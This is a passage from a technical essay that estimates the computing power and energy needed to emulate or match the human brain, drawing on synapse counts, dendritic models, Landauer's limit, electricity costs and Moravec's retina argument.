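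Neither scenario is an upper limit. Both omit neuromodulators, glial cells and the long-term plasticity needed to form new memories, and a highly detailed neuron model could have hundreds of compartments instead of five.

### Updating at every step or only after a spike

A time-step simulation updates every element at every tick of its clock. Suppose the brain has 10^14 synapses, a tick lasts 0.1 milliseconds and each update takes 10 FLOP. There are 10,000 ticks in a second, so the synapses need

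10^14 × 10^4 × 10 = 10^19 FLOP/s, or 10,000 petaflop/s.

An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If that happens once per second on average, the same synapses need

10^14 × 1 × 10 = 10^15 FLOP/s, or 1 petaflop/s.

The biology is the same in both cases. The first program does 10,000 times as much work because it visits each synapse 10,000 times for every spike that arrives.

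The program can skip these visits if it knows how a synapse changes between spikes. For instance, if the effect of a spike fades exponentially with time constant τ, the program can store the time of the last spike and the strength of the effect just after it, *s₀*. When the next spike arrives after a delay Δt, the remaining strength is s₀·e^(−Δt/τ), which takes one short calculation however long the delay was. This doesn't work if the synapse also depends on something that keeps changing, such as the voltage of the surrounding membrane.

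Event-driven updating can save much less computation for neurons. A neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second gets a new input every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so an event-driven program would have to update it about as often as a time-step program does. Updates to Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are even harder to skip because their voltages and gates change continuously. The table shows the computation needed for each part of the example with 10^11 neurons, assuming 5 FLOP per step for the integrate-and-fire model and 1,200 FLOP per millisecond for each Hodgkin–Huxley compartment.

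| Part of the model | Method | petaflop/s (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 synapses | Every 0.1 ms | 10,000 (10^19) |
| 10^14 synapses | One event per second | 1 (10^15) |
| Integrate-and-fire neurons | Every 0.1 ms | 5 (5×10^15) |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, five compartments | Every 0.1 ms | 600 (6×10^17) |

When synapses are event-driven, the neurons account for most of the computation. The total is about 6 petaflop/s for the simple neurons and about 600 petaflop/s for the complex ones. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise found that their more complex scenario needed several orders of magnitude less computing power when only the synapses were event-driven.

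These savings are in arithmetic, but an event-driven program also has to keep a queue of spikes and deliver each one at the right time. In a dense network with many spikes, this extra work can cancel much of the gain. Software for such simulations on ordinary AI chips is still scarce.

The choice of method explains much of the gap between the roadmap's estimate and Carlsmith's. If we keep the roadmap's 10^15 synapses and 10 FLOP per update but count one event per synapse per second instead of a thousand steps, level 4 needs 10 petaflop/s (10^16 FLOP/s) for its synapses. That is within Carlsmith's range of 0.01 to 100 petaflop/s, even though the model is just as detailed.

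### What dendrites compute

A point neuron has no dendrites. In a real neuron, inputs that arrive close together on a dendrite can affect each other before their signals reach the cell body.

One important cause is the NMDA receptor, a channel at many synapses that magnesium ions block when the neuron is at rest. It opens only if the synapse releases its transmitter while the voltage of the nearby membrane is already raised. Several spikes that reach the same stretch of dendrite together can therefore have a much larger effect than the same spikes spread over the whole neuron, and can even trigger a spike that stays within that branch. If the brain uses this effect, a program that only adds up synaptic weights will give the wrong output for some inputs.

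In a 2021 study in *Neuron*, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how complicated a neuron's input-output behavior is. They fed random spikes to the synapses of a detailed compartmental model of a pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron found in the cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output with one-millisecond precision. A good match took a network with five to eight layers. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, one hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from this one kind of channel and its interaction with the dendrites.

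Networks that deep have millions of adjustable weights. If one has five million and uses each weight once per millisecond, at 2 FLOP per use, it needs 10^10 FLOP per second to imitate one neuron. Imitating 10^11 neurons would take 10^21 FLOP per second, or a million petaflop/s. Carlsmith thought the requirement was unlikely to exceed this level.

Counting compartments gives nearly the same number. An example in the roadmap's appendix uses 10^4 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron and gives a total of 1.2×10^18 FLOP per second. But Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 FLOP is for one millisecond, so the total should be a thousand times larger, about 1.2×10^21. According to Carlsmith, Ray Kurzweil's 2005 upper bound is lower, at 10^19 FLOP per second, and allows a thousand calculations per synaptic event for interactions in the dendrites.

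The estimate of a million petaflop/s for a brain depends on the type of deep network used to imitate each cell, and another type might need far less computation. In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues designed an artificial neuron with internal memories that fade at different speeds. It matched the input and output of the same kind of simulated cell with fewer than ten thousand adjustable parameters, where the deep network had needed millions of weights. If each parameter again takes 2 FLOP per millisecond, 10^11 such neurons need about 2,000 petaflop/s (2×10^18), 500 times less than the earlier estimate.

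Even simpler models can do well if the target is less strict. Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues reported in 2018 that their model could predict the voltage at the cell body of another simulated pyramidal cell with over 90 per cent accuracy. The model added the inputs linearly and then applied one non-linear function to the total. They used input patterns meant to resemble those in a living brain, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues used random ones. Dendrites may rarely do the most complicated things they are capable of in normal use.

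Models with a handful of compartments also have support. A review by Andreas Herz and colleagues, which the roadmap cites, concluded that such models can do most of the computation that biologists know to be relevant to particular tasks, except possibly some forms of non-linear processing in dendrites. Zanichelli and colleagues write that two to five compartments are thought to be enough in many situations, but they cite Carlsmith for this, so it shouldn't count as a second, independent opinion.

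The disagreement is partly about how accurate a model neuron must be. A 10 per cent error could be harmless, or it could spread through the network until the simulated brain behaves quite differently from the real one. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested tolerating errors smaller than the brain's own noise, since a real neuron's response to the same input varies. By that standard, a model that predicts every spike to the millisecond may be more precise than necessary.

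The studies by Beniaguev, Spieler and Ujfalussy all tested imitations of simulated cells. They show that much of a cell's complexity can be compressed, which makes the million petaflop/s figure look far too high for dendrites alone. Because they don't show that a brain made of the compressed cells would think or learn normally, it is hard to rule out Jonas's guess that dendrites could multiply the requirement by up to 100,000. But the best imitations so far suggest a multiplier in the lower part of his range.

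### Neuromodulators, glia and proteins

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond, often across a whole region and for much longer than a spike lasts. They include hundreds of kinds of neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues describe many behavioural defects in worms that lack particular neuropeptides. In flies, neuropeptides help regulate feeding, aggression and sleep, and in humans, oxytocin influences the bond between mothers and newborns. A model without any neuromodulators would probably behave wrongly, even if every synapse were correct.

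Simulating the brain's chemicals may not take much computing power. A program could divide the brain into small cubes and track the concentration of each chemical in each cube. A 1.4-litre brain holds 1.4×10^12 cubes with sides of 10 micrometres (the roadmap gives 1.4×10^18, which is too high). If the program tracked 100 chemicals in each cube, updated each one ten times per second and used 10 FLOP per update, it would need 1.4×10^16 FLOP per second, or 14 petaflop/s. These inputs are guesses, but they would have to be far too low for this to be the largest part of the computation.

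Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons. If each needed as much computation as a neuron's firing decision, simulating them would add only about as much computation as all the neurons' firing decisions require. The bigger problem is that nobody knows which of their functions the program should reproduce.

Estimates based on proteins are much higher. Carlsmith reports that the philosopher Paul Thagard counted each protein in the brain as a processor and arrived at 10^21 calculations per second, or a million petaflop/s if each calculation is 1 FLOP. The roadmap gives 10^23 for the same estimate. Thagard's arithmetic is also doubtful, because in the passage Carlsmith quotes, he multiplies a billion by 100 billion and gets 10^17 proteins instead of 10^20.

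The larger problem is that the number of proteins is a poor measure of the computation that matters. A synapse contains many kinds of protein, but many of them may serve the same few basic functions, such as starting a change in the synapse's strength and then maintaining it. If so, a model with a handful of variables per synapse could replace thousands of molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom thought such a model would probably reproduce most of what experimenters observe, but left open whether some forms of learning need the full chemistry.

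Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project to simulate pieces of cortex in biological detail, estimated in 2012 that a very detailed brain simulation would need about 1,000 petaflop/s (10^18 FLOP/s). In a 2018 video, he estimated that a real-time molecular simulation would need about 4×10^14 petaflop/s (4×10^29 FLOP/s). Carlsmith cites both figures in his survey, and they differ because they describe different models. The molecular figure is a good estimate of what a person's mind requires only if no simulation that leaves out individual molecules could reproduce that mind.

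Molecular simulation is also too slow to test this directly. Zanichelli and colleagues note that programs that follow individual atoms usually cover less than a millionth of a second of biological time, or a few millionths on very fast machines, while processes in ion channels often take thousandths of a second or longer. They expect such programs to supply measurements for simpler models, not to simulate a brain.

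The roadmap's estimates for the middle levels of its table also look too high, because many chemical processes are slow. At level 6, the program updates 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments 10,000 times per second. Some chemicals, such as calcium near a synapse, do change that quickly, but gene expression takes minutes to hours. If ten updates per second were enough for most of the chemicals, the computing power required would fall about a thousandfold, to 10^7 petaflop/s (10^22 flop/s), which is still out of reach.

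### What worms and flies have shown

Simulating small animals is the best way to find out which details matter, because biologists have complete wiring diagrams for some of them and the simulations need relatively little computing power. The adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. At 10 FLOP per synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, simulating its synapses takes 0.005 petaflop/s (5×10^12 FLOP/s), a small fraction of what one AI accelerator can do.

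In 2024, Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the brain emulation report, and colleagues published a model of the whole fly brain that used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They took the connections from the wiring diagram and used each neuron's predicted transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. When they activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar or water, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to those tastes and which are needed to start feeding. It also reproduced parts of the circuit for grooming the antennae.

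This is good evidence that wiring and simple neurons are enough to predict a lot of neural activity, since the model had no detailed dendrites and its cells were almost identical apart from their connections. It is weaker evidence about whole minds, because predicting which neurons respond to sugar is much easier than reproducing a fly that gets hungry, learns where food is and changes its behaviour over a day. Neuropeptides, which the model left out, help to control some of those changes.

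The wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* was not enough on its own to produce a faithful simulation of the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer models, which connect the simulated nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings, reproduce specific behaviours. The body matters because movement changes what the worm senses, which then changes its next movement. A brain model without this feedback may fail even if it simulates the neurons correctly.

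Computing power would not be the obstacle even if the model neurons had to be far more detailed. If each of the worm's 302 neurons needed as much computation as a human neuron at the roadmap's level 6, including all its internal chemistry, the total would be about 30 petaflop/s (3×10^16), little more than 1 per cent of LineShine's speed. With 10^4 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron, the worm would need less than 0.004 petaflop/s (4×10^12). Worm neurons are much smaller and simpler in shape than human ones, so both figures are probably too high.

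Modellers lack data. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strong each connection is, which receptors it uses or how it changes. Recordings of activity could help fill in these values, but biologists have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once, and only for short periods. One analysis cited by Zanichelli and colleagues suggests that models trained only on recordings would need almost ten times as much worm data as exists to become highly predictive.

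They recommend collecting the wiring, the molecules and the activity from the same individual animals, starting with worms, fish larvae and flies. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed using such data to build the most detailed model possible, then removing details one at a time until its behaviour changes. Nobody has done this for a whole animal. Until someone does, the choice between 10 petaflop/s and 10 million petaflop/s for a human brain will depend largely on how one weighs the success of simple models against the biology they leave out.

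## Energy limits and the power bill

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for certain steps in any computation, so that power limits how many of those steps the brain can take per second. This limit may rule out the highest estimates even before anyone has settled which biological details matter.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a program resets it to 0 either way. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the cell's surroundings must gain at least as much. At absolute temperature T, they do so by absorbing at least this much heat:

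E = kT ln 2

At the brain's temperature of about 310 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38×10^−23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3×10^−21 joules. At 20 watts, that allows at most about 7×10^21 bit erasures per second.

The true ceiling is probably somewhat lower, because the brain doesn't use all of its 20 watts for computing. Carlsmith cites a loose estimate that 40 per cent of the brain's energy goes to tasks other than signalling, such as making proteins. Cold weather doesn't raise the ceiling, because the brain sheds its heat through the skull and the blood, which stay warm.

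Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, gives a ceiling of 1.6×10^22, more than twice as high. He used 1.3×10^−21 joules per bit, which is too low for body temperature. He probably multiplied kT by the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, which gives exactly that figure.

### From erasures to FLOP/s

An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and returns one. If a computer adds 58 and 23 and keeps only 81, nobody can work out which two numbers it started with. An n-bit FLOP therefore erases at least n bits, unless the computer saves one of the inputs.

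Real circuits also erase intermediate results. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates a realistic loss of N log N bits for N-bit numbers, or 24 bits for 8-bit numbers if the logarithm is base 2. Carlsmith cites a study in which the most efficient digital multiplier erases 8N² bits. He also cites a source that counts about 3,000 transistors in an 8-bit multiplier, each of which erases roughly one bit when it switches.

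| Assumption about one 8-bit FLOP | Bits erased | Most that 20 W allows, in petaflop/s (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per FLOP | 1 | 7 million (7×10^21) |
| Only the surplus input | 8 | 900,000 (9×10^20) |
| N log N | 24 | 300,000 (3×10^20) |
| Efficient digital multiplier | 512 | 10,000 (10^19) |
| One bit per transistor | 3,000 | 2,000 (2×10^18) |

The lower rows describe a digital chip that uses as much power as the brain. Their limits apply to the brain only if it discards as many bits as the chip does, and it may not. An analogue circuit, for example, can multiply two 8-bit currents with four to eight transistors.

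Even the top row assumes that each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce such a step. Carlsmith extends his bridge example to explain why. If every brick needs a pound of mortar and the old bridge contains 100,000 pounds of it, then 100,000 bricks are enough, provided the old bridge is made of brick. If it is steel, we can infer very little from the amount of mortar about how many bricks are enough.

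### Could the brain avoid erasing bits?

In principle, a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything. It can save the inputs it would otherwise lose, then run parts of the calculation backwards to clear its memory. The extra time and memory seem manageable. Factorising RSA-240, for instance, loses no information, because only one pair of primes gives that product. The long search for those primes therefore did not need to erase any bits, so a low count of erasures does not prove that a calculation is easy.

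To benefit from this, a machine must also avoid nearly all other energy losses. Michael Frank, who works on these reversible computers, has said they would make today's best devices look as crude as chiselled stone tablets. The brain seems badly suited to reversible computing because it is warm, its parts are large, it boosts signals to overcome noise, and it relies on diffusion, which always increases entropy. The physicist Jess Riedel added that vision has to discard information, since trillions of photons may reach the eye before a person decides to dodge left or right.

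Not all the experts agreed. Frank thought some brain processes might be close to reversible, and Paul Christiano pointed out that evolution could have used reversible steps from the start if any were available.

The brain's use of ATP as fuel suggests a tighter limit. One molecule of ATP releases about 25 kT, so a brain running on 20 watts can use at most about 2×10^20 molecules per second. If the brain needs at least one molecule to do the work of a FLOP, 200,000 petaflop/s (2×10^20) would be enough to match it. Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten, which would lower the figure to 20,000 petaflop/s (2×10^19).

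This argument does not use Landauer's principle. Carlsmith acknowledges that the arguments he finds most persuasive are about how wasteful the brain's machinery is, and that kT ln 2 has no special importance in them. He still thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain's abilities takes more than 7 million petaflop/s (7×10^21). That seems reasonable, but it rests more on a judgement about biology than on a law of physics.

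### Simulated physics can cost more

The roadmap's figure for tracking single molecules, 10^28 petaflop/s (10^43 FLOP/s), is more than 10^21 times the Landauer ceiling. The two figures are compatible. Molecules colliding in a glass of water erase no information, because the laws of their motion also work in reverse, but a computer that follows each molecule has to do an enormous amount of arithmetic. Similarly, a computer has to solve equations to work out when an ion channel opens, even though the channel itself simply opens.

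The limit method can therefore suggest how much computing power a behavioural equivalent needs, but it can't set a maximum for an emulation, which may have to include chemistry that contributes nothing to thought. Even if the method is sound, the first emulation could need more than 10^11 petaflop/s (10^26 FLOP/s), as some Metaculus forecasters allowed.

Sandberg's comparison shows how easy it is to mix the two up. He divided his ceiling among all the brain's synapses and compared each share with the 1.2 million FLOP per second that one Hodgkin–Huxley compartment needs. Each share was only 16.6 times larger, so he concluded that synapses are fairly efficient computers. With the correct energy per bit, the ratio is about 7. His conclusion follows only if a synapse's job is to solve the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and he notes himself that Izhikevich's much simpler model may be enough.

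*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) uses Landauer's limit to argue that cognition depends mainly on ion channels and other proteins in the cell membrane, rather than on all the molecular activity in a neuron. If that is right, an emulation could leave out most of the chemistry in the roadmap's finer levels.

### How far above the limit the brain works

Simon Laughlin and colleagues, who studied vision in blowflies, estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum of kT ln 2 for each bit. *Brain activity and cognition* gives their figure for the energy per bit as about 5×10^−14 joules, or 17 million times the minimum. It equates this with 10^4 molecules of ATP, but that many would supply only about 10^−15 joules, which is still more than 300,000 times the minimum. A spike in the human cortex releases about 6×10^10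 kT and, on the simplest view, carries a single bit.

Most of this energy goes to moving signals. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated the energy neurons use to combine their inputs from the energy they use to send the results elsewhere. An abstract of the work, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation in the cortex at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts. Counting only the 0.1 watts lowers the Landauer ceiling for the cortex to about 3×10^19 erasures per second. Levy and Calvert also found that the neurons' computation was about 10^8 times less efficient than the ideal.

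The split between computation and communication depends on what counts as computation. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) separated the two within the neuron and attributed 99.998 per cent of its energy use to communication. They predicted that one aspect of computation, defined this narrowly, comes close to the physical limit. The energy used for communication isn't wasted, since a brain that couldn't move signals would be useless.

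Sandberg also tried to estimate how much information the brain loses. In one simple model, a network of neurons loses about 1 bit per neuron per spike. At one spike per second, 10^11 neurons would lose 10^11 bits per second, which requires at least about 3×10^−10 watts. He calls this a very weak bound, and the model neuron is much simplified.

Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, make the opposite claim. They report that the brain reaches 79 per cent of the efficiency that Landauer's principle allows. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives the same calculation in full. It multiplies 6.24×10^18 FLOP per second by 128 erased bits per FLOP and by the minimum energy per bit to get 2.37 watts, which is 79 per cent of the roughly 3 watts the brain uses for computing and communication.

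The figure of 6.24×10^18 FLOP per second, however, is a theoretical maximum rather than a measurement. It is estimated from a theory in which groups of neurons store information in long repeating patterns. Ma and Guo's example network of ten neurons fires 167 times per second on average, far faster than the brain as a whole could sustain. If the real computing power were a thousand times lower, the same calculation would give an efficiency of less than 0.1 per cent. Measurements of the energy a spike uses are much better evidence.

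### What the electricity would cost

The power needed, in watts, is the computing speed in FLOP/s divided by the number of FLOPs the machine performs per joule. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) collects efficiency figures for current hardware. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, performs 5.9×10^10 FLOP per joule in 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's R200, a 2026 AI accelerator, has a rated peak of about 2.5×10^13 FLOP per joule in 4-bit arithmetic. For real AI workloads, Sharma uses 10^12 FLOP per joule, which roughly accounts for moving data, cooling and idle time.

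The table assumes that electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

| Speed in petaflop/s (FLOP/s) | El Capitan's efficiency | Sharma's working figure | R200 at rated peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (10^15) | 17 kW, $1.70 an hour | 1 kW, $0.10 an hour | 40 W, $0.004 an hour |
| 100 (10^17) | 1.7 MW, $170 an hour | 100 kW, $10 an hour | 4 kW, $0.40 an hour |
| 10,000 (10^19) | 170 MW, $17,000 an hour | 10 MW, $1,000 an hour | 400 kW, $40 an hour |

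Cooling and power conversion would add roughly 20 to 50 per cent to the figures in the first and last columns. The last column is also optimistic because 4-bit numbers may be too coarse for a brain model, and because the chip reaches its rated peak only when it can skip many multiplications by zero.

By the working figure, a 1 petaflop/s computer uses as much power as 50 brains, a 100 petaflop/s computer as much as 5,000, and a 10,000 petaflop/s computer as much as 500,000. Running these computers continuously for a year would use about $900, $90,000 and $9 million of electricity, respectively. At the same electricity price, a brain's 20 watts would cost a fifth of a cent per hour, although food costs more than electricity for the same amount of energy.

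Whether the brain is far more efficient than any computer, as people often say, depends on how many FLOP/s it takes to run a mind. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, current chips running on the brain's 20 watts would perform 0.02 petaflop/s (2×10^13 FLOP/s). If that were enough to run a mind, they would already match the brain's efficiency. If a mind needs 100 petaflop/s, they are 5,000 times less efficient.

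These estimates also go out of date as computers become more efficient. In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that reducing this to the brain's level would take about 120 years of progress. Sandberg pointed out that an average computer of the time used about 25 nanojoules per operation, so Krauss's figure implied around 400,000 petaflop/s (4×10^20). At the 2026 working figure, that speed would take 400 megawatts, or 1/25,000 of Krauss's estimate.

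Biologically detailed brain simulations also use a lot of power in practice. *Information Thermodynamics* puts the power use of the Blue Brain Project's supercomputer at about 400 kilowatts, or 20,000 times a brain's, and that project simulated only pieces of cortex.

### Energy per synaptic event

The brain uses roughly 10^−14 joules, or about 10^5 molecules of ATP, to transmit one signal across a synapse. At the 2026 working figure of 10^−12 joules per FLOP, a chip would use 100 times as much energy if it needed 1 FLOP per synaptic event, and 10,000 times as much, or 10^−10 joules, if it needed 100 FLOP.

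This comparison probably overstates the chip's efficiency. AI accelerators are efficient when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, but a brain simulation has to fetch the weights of scattered synapses from memory as spikes arrive. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 2×10^−14 joules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3×10^−9 joules, about 64,000 times as much.

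For 10^14 synaptic events per second, the additions would take 2 watts and the fetching 130 kilowatts. The fetching figure is close to a worst case, because an 8-bit weight is much smaller than two 32-bit numbers, and a program can store the weights for all of a neuron's outgoing synapses together so that one spike needs only a few long reads. Even with these savings, the memory traffic might exceed a brain's power budget, while the arithmetic could use only a small fraction of it.

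Neuromorphic hardware reduces this traffic by placing memory beside the circuits that use it and sending signals only when a neuron fires. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* warns that a power budget must cover communication, memory access and supporting infrastructure as well as computation. The figures above are calculated from single operations, so they leave out much of the energy a complete machine would use.

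### The smallest and most frugal machine

At room temperature, a computer that erased only 8 bits per FLOP could run at 1 petaflop/s on about 23 microwatts. With 512 erasures per FLOP, it would need 1.5 milliwatts. Even 10,000 petaflop/s would take between 0.2 and 15 watts, less than a brain uses. Cooling the computer reduces the minimum energy per bit, but on Earth a refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the cooling saved. A machine in deep space could benefit from its already cold surroundings.

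Ordinary chips are unlikely to get close to these figures. Carlsmith reports that they use 10^5 to 10^6 times the Landauer minimum per erased bit, and that engineers expect progress to level off between 10^3 and 10^5 times the minimum. At best, that would be a thousandfold improvement, cutting the power needed for 1 petaflop/s from a kilowatt to a watt and for 10,000 petaflop/s to 10 kilowatts. Reversible computers could use less energy, but according to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, they are unlikely to work at useful speeds. Frank regards the trade-off between speed and energy loss as their biggest problem.

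Wires may set a separate minimum on energy use. According to the essay *Brain Efficiency*, moving one bit a millimetre along a wire takes 10^−14 to 10^−13 joules, and better manufacturing lowers this only slightly. If each of 10^14 synaptic events per second moved one bit one millimetre, the wires alone would use 1 to 10 watts, which is similar to the brain's power use. Light can carry signals over long distances with much less energy, but optical parts are too bulky for the short connections inside a chip.

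The ultimate physical limit on a computer's size is too loose to guide its design. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter occupying one litre could perform at most 5×10^50 operations per second, though its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. If each operation counts as a FLOP and the limit scales with mass, 1 petaflop/s would require less mass than that of an electron.

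Heat is a more practical limit on size. The brain needs 750 to 1,000 millilitres of blood per minute, and Sandberg thinks it has fairly little spare cooling capacity because the blood arrives at body temperature. At the efficiency computers now achieve in practice, a machine running at 1 petaflop/s would give off about half as much heat as one R200 accelerator, so it could be quite small. At 10,000 petaflop/s, it would give off 10 megawatts of heat, about half the power the supercomputer Frontier uses, and would need a building with industrial cooling.

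## Scaling up from brain functions that machines already match

A third approach, after counting signals and applying energy limits, ignores how neurons work. It starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer program already does, takes the computing power that the program needs, and scales it up:

FLOP/s for the brain = FLOP/s for the program ÷ the part's share of the brain

Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It estimates the computing power needed to match the brain's behaviour by dividing the computing power a program uses to perform a brain function by the share of the brain that performs it. Both numbers are uncertain, because the program may do only some of what that tissue does, and people disagree about how to measure the tissue's share of the brain.

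### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Moravec, who wrote vision programs, gave the best-known example in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons, but only a million of them, the ganglion cells, send fibres to the rest of the brain. Each ganglion cell signals a difference in brightness in one small patch of the image, either across space (an edge) or over time (a movement).

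Moravec therefore treated the retina as a device that makes a million edge or motion detections, ten times per second. In his experience, a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second

He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second, or 0.1 petaflop/s if one instruction counts as one FLOP.

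The scaling factor is uncertain because estimates of the retina's volume differ. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which would make a 1,500-millilitre brain at least 30,000 times larger. Carlsmith cites Sarpeshkar's larger figure for the retina, 0.4 millilitres, which lowers the factor to about 4,000 and the estimate for the brain to 0.004 petaflop/s (4×10^12).

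Moravec checked his result against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each, or 3×10^12 per second. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction. If Kasparov could apply only a thousandth, the same calculation would give 3 petaflop/s (3×10^15) for the brain.

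Moravec's total allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he accepted was probably too few to simulate one. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of about a thousand neurons. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) pointed out that nobody knew enough about the cortex to write such programs, but he still took Moravec's figure seriously as a lower bound. Bostrom's own estimate, based on synapses, was a thousand times higher, and he suggested that redundancy in the brain might explain the gap. He expected the retina to have less redundancy than the cortex, because evolution has presumably optimised a simple task like finding edges more thoroughly. His estimate also assumed an implausibly high firing rate, which is a better explanation for most of the gap.

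### How the hardware forecast turned out

Moravec predicted that computers with this much power would reach homes before 2030. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

Computers reached the speed Moravec wanted on time. In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler put the speed of a high-end 2017 gaming chip at about 0.01 petaflop/s (10^13), a tenth of Moravec's figure. By 2020 the V100 was fast enough, but it cost ten times his target price. In January 2025, Nvidia launched the RTX 5080, a $999 graphics card for home computers rated at about 0.11 petaflop/s (1.1×10^14) in 16-bit arithmetic and half that in 32-bit.

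A graphics card reaches such speeds only on large batches of similar calculations, but Moravec meant a general-purpose computer. He made the same distinction for Deep Blue, which he rated at 3×10^12 instructions per second for chess and only 10^9 for anything else. The card also has far too little memory by his standard. He allowed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, or 100 terabytes, whereas the RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes.

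Moravec expected AI to improve along with the hardware, as programs for vision, speech and chess had. In a comment published with the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because computing speed seemed to limit progress there. In the fields they chose instead, the limit might be how much knowledge a program has. If so, a home computer as fast as a brain would not be enough to make those programs work.

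### What the retina does besides finding edges

Moravec's estimate covers only part of what the retina does. The retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, responds when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to an enormous range of light levels, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump from one point to another, and biologists may yet discover other functions.

One way to include all of this is to train an artificial neural network to predict the spikes of real ganglion cells. Carlsmith estimated the computing power for two such models. In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network on salamander cells responding to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the cells' activity. The best possible score is about 0.8, because the cells' responses vary even when the scene is the same. Predicting one cell for one second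 takes about 2×10^10 FLOP, but most of that computation is in the first layer, which many cells can share. If 2,500 cells share it, each cell takes about 10^7 FLOP per second, and a million cells take 0.01 petaflop/s (10^13 FLOP per second).

Two years earlier, Eleanor Batty and colleagues had built a two-layer network for primate cells that captured about 80 per cent of the explainable variation. It takes about 10^5 FLOP for each 0.83 milliseconds. Carlsmith wasn't sure how much of the network different cells could share, so he assumed one network per cell. This gives 0.1 petaflop/s (10^14 FLOP/s) for the retina, as much as Moravec allowed for the entire brain.

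The table shows Carlsmith's estimates for the whole brain, in petaflop/s, with FLOP/s in brackets.

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's retina (10^9) | From the salamander network (10^13) | From the primate network (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 0.004 to 0.1 (4×10^12 to 10^14) | 40 to 1,000 (4×10^16 to 10^18) | 400 to 10,000 (4×10^17 to 10^19) |
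| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.001 to 0.01 (10^12 to 10^13) | 10 to 100 (10^16 to 10^17) | 100 to 1,000 (10^17 to 10^18) |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 0.1 to 1 (10^14 to 10^15) | 1,000 to 10,000 (10^18 to 10^19) | 10,000 to 100,000 (10^19 to 10^20) |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 0.004 (4×10^12) | 40 (4×10^16) | 400 (4×10^17) |

The estimates differ by a factor of 100 million. This is the 1,000-fold difference between the scaling factors multiplied by a 100,000-fold disagreement about the retina itself.

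Moravec preferred to scale by mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. According to Carlsmith, Sandberg objected that the retina's tissue has a different structure and constraints, and preferred to scale by neuron count. If most of the computation happens at synapses, as in the signal-counting estimates, synapse count is the natural choice, and even Moravec's low estimate for the retina then implies as much as 1 petaflop/s for the whole brain.

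The networks probably use more computation than the retina's job requires. The salamander network needs about 2×10^10 FLOP per second to handle a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 points. An efficient image classifier uses half as much computation to sort much larger colour images into a thousand categories, at ten images per second. That work must include finding edges, so it would be odd if the retina's share of vision needed more computation than the whole task. The networks' designers also didn't try to find the smallest adequate model. A network that predicts each cell's spikes also copies the tissue's signals, which is closer to emulation than to behavioural equivalence.

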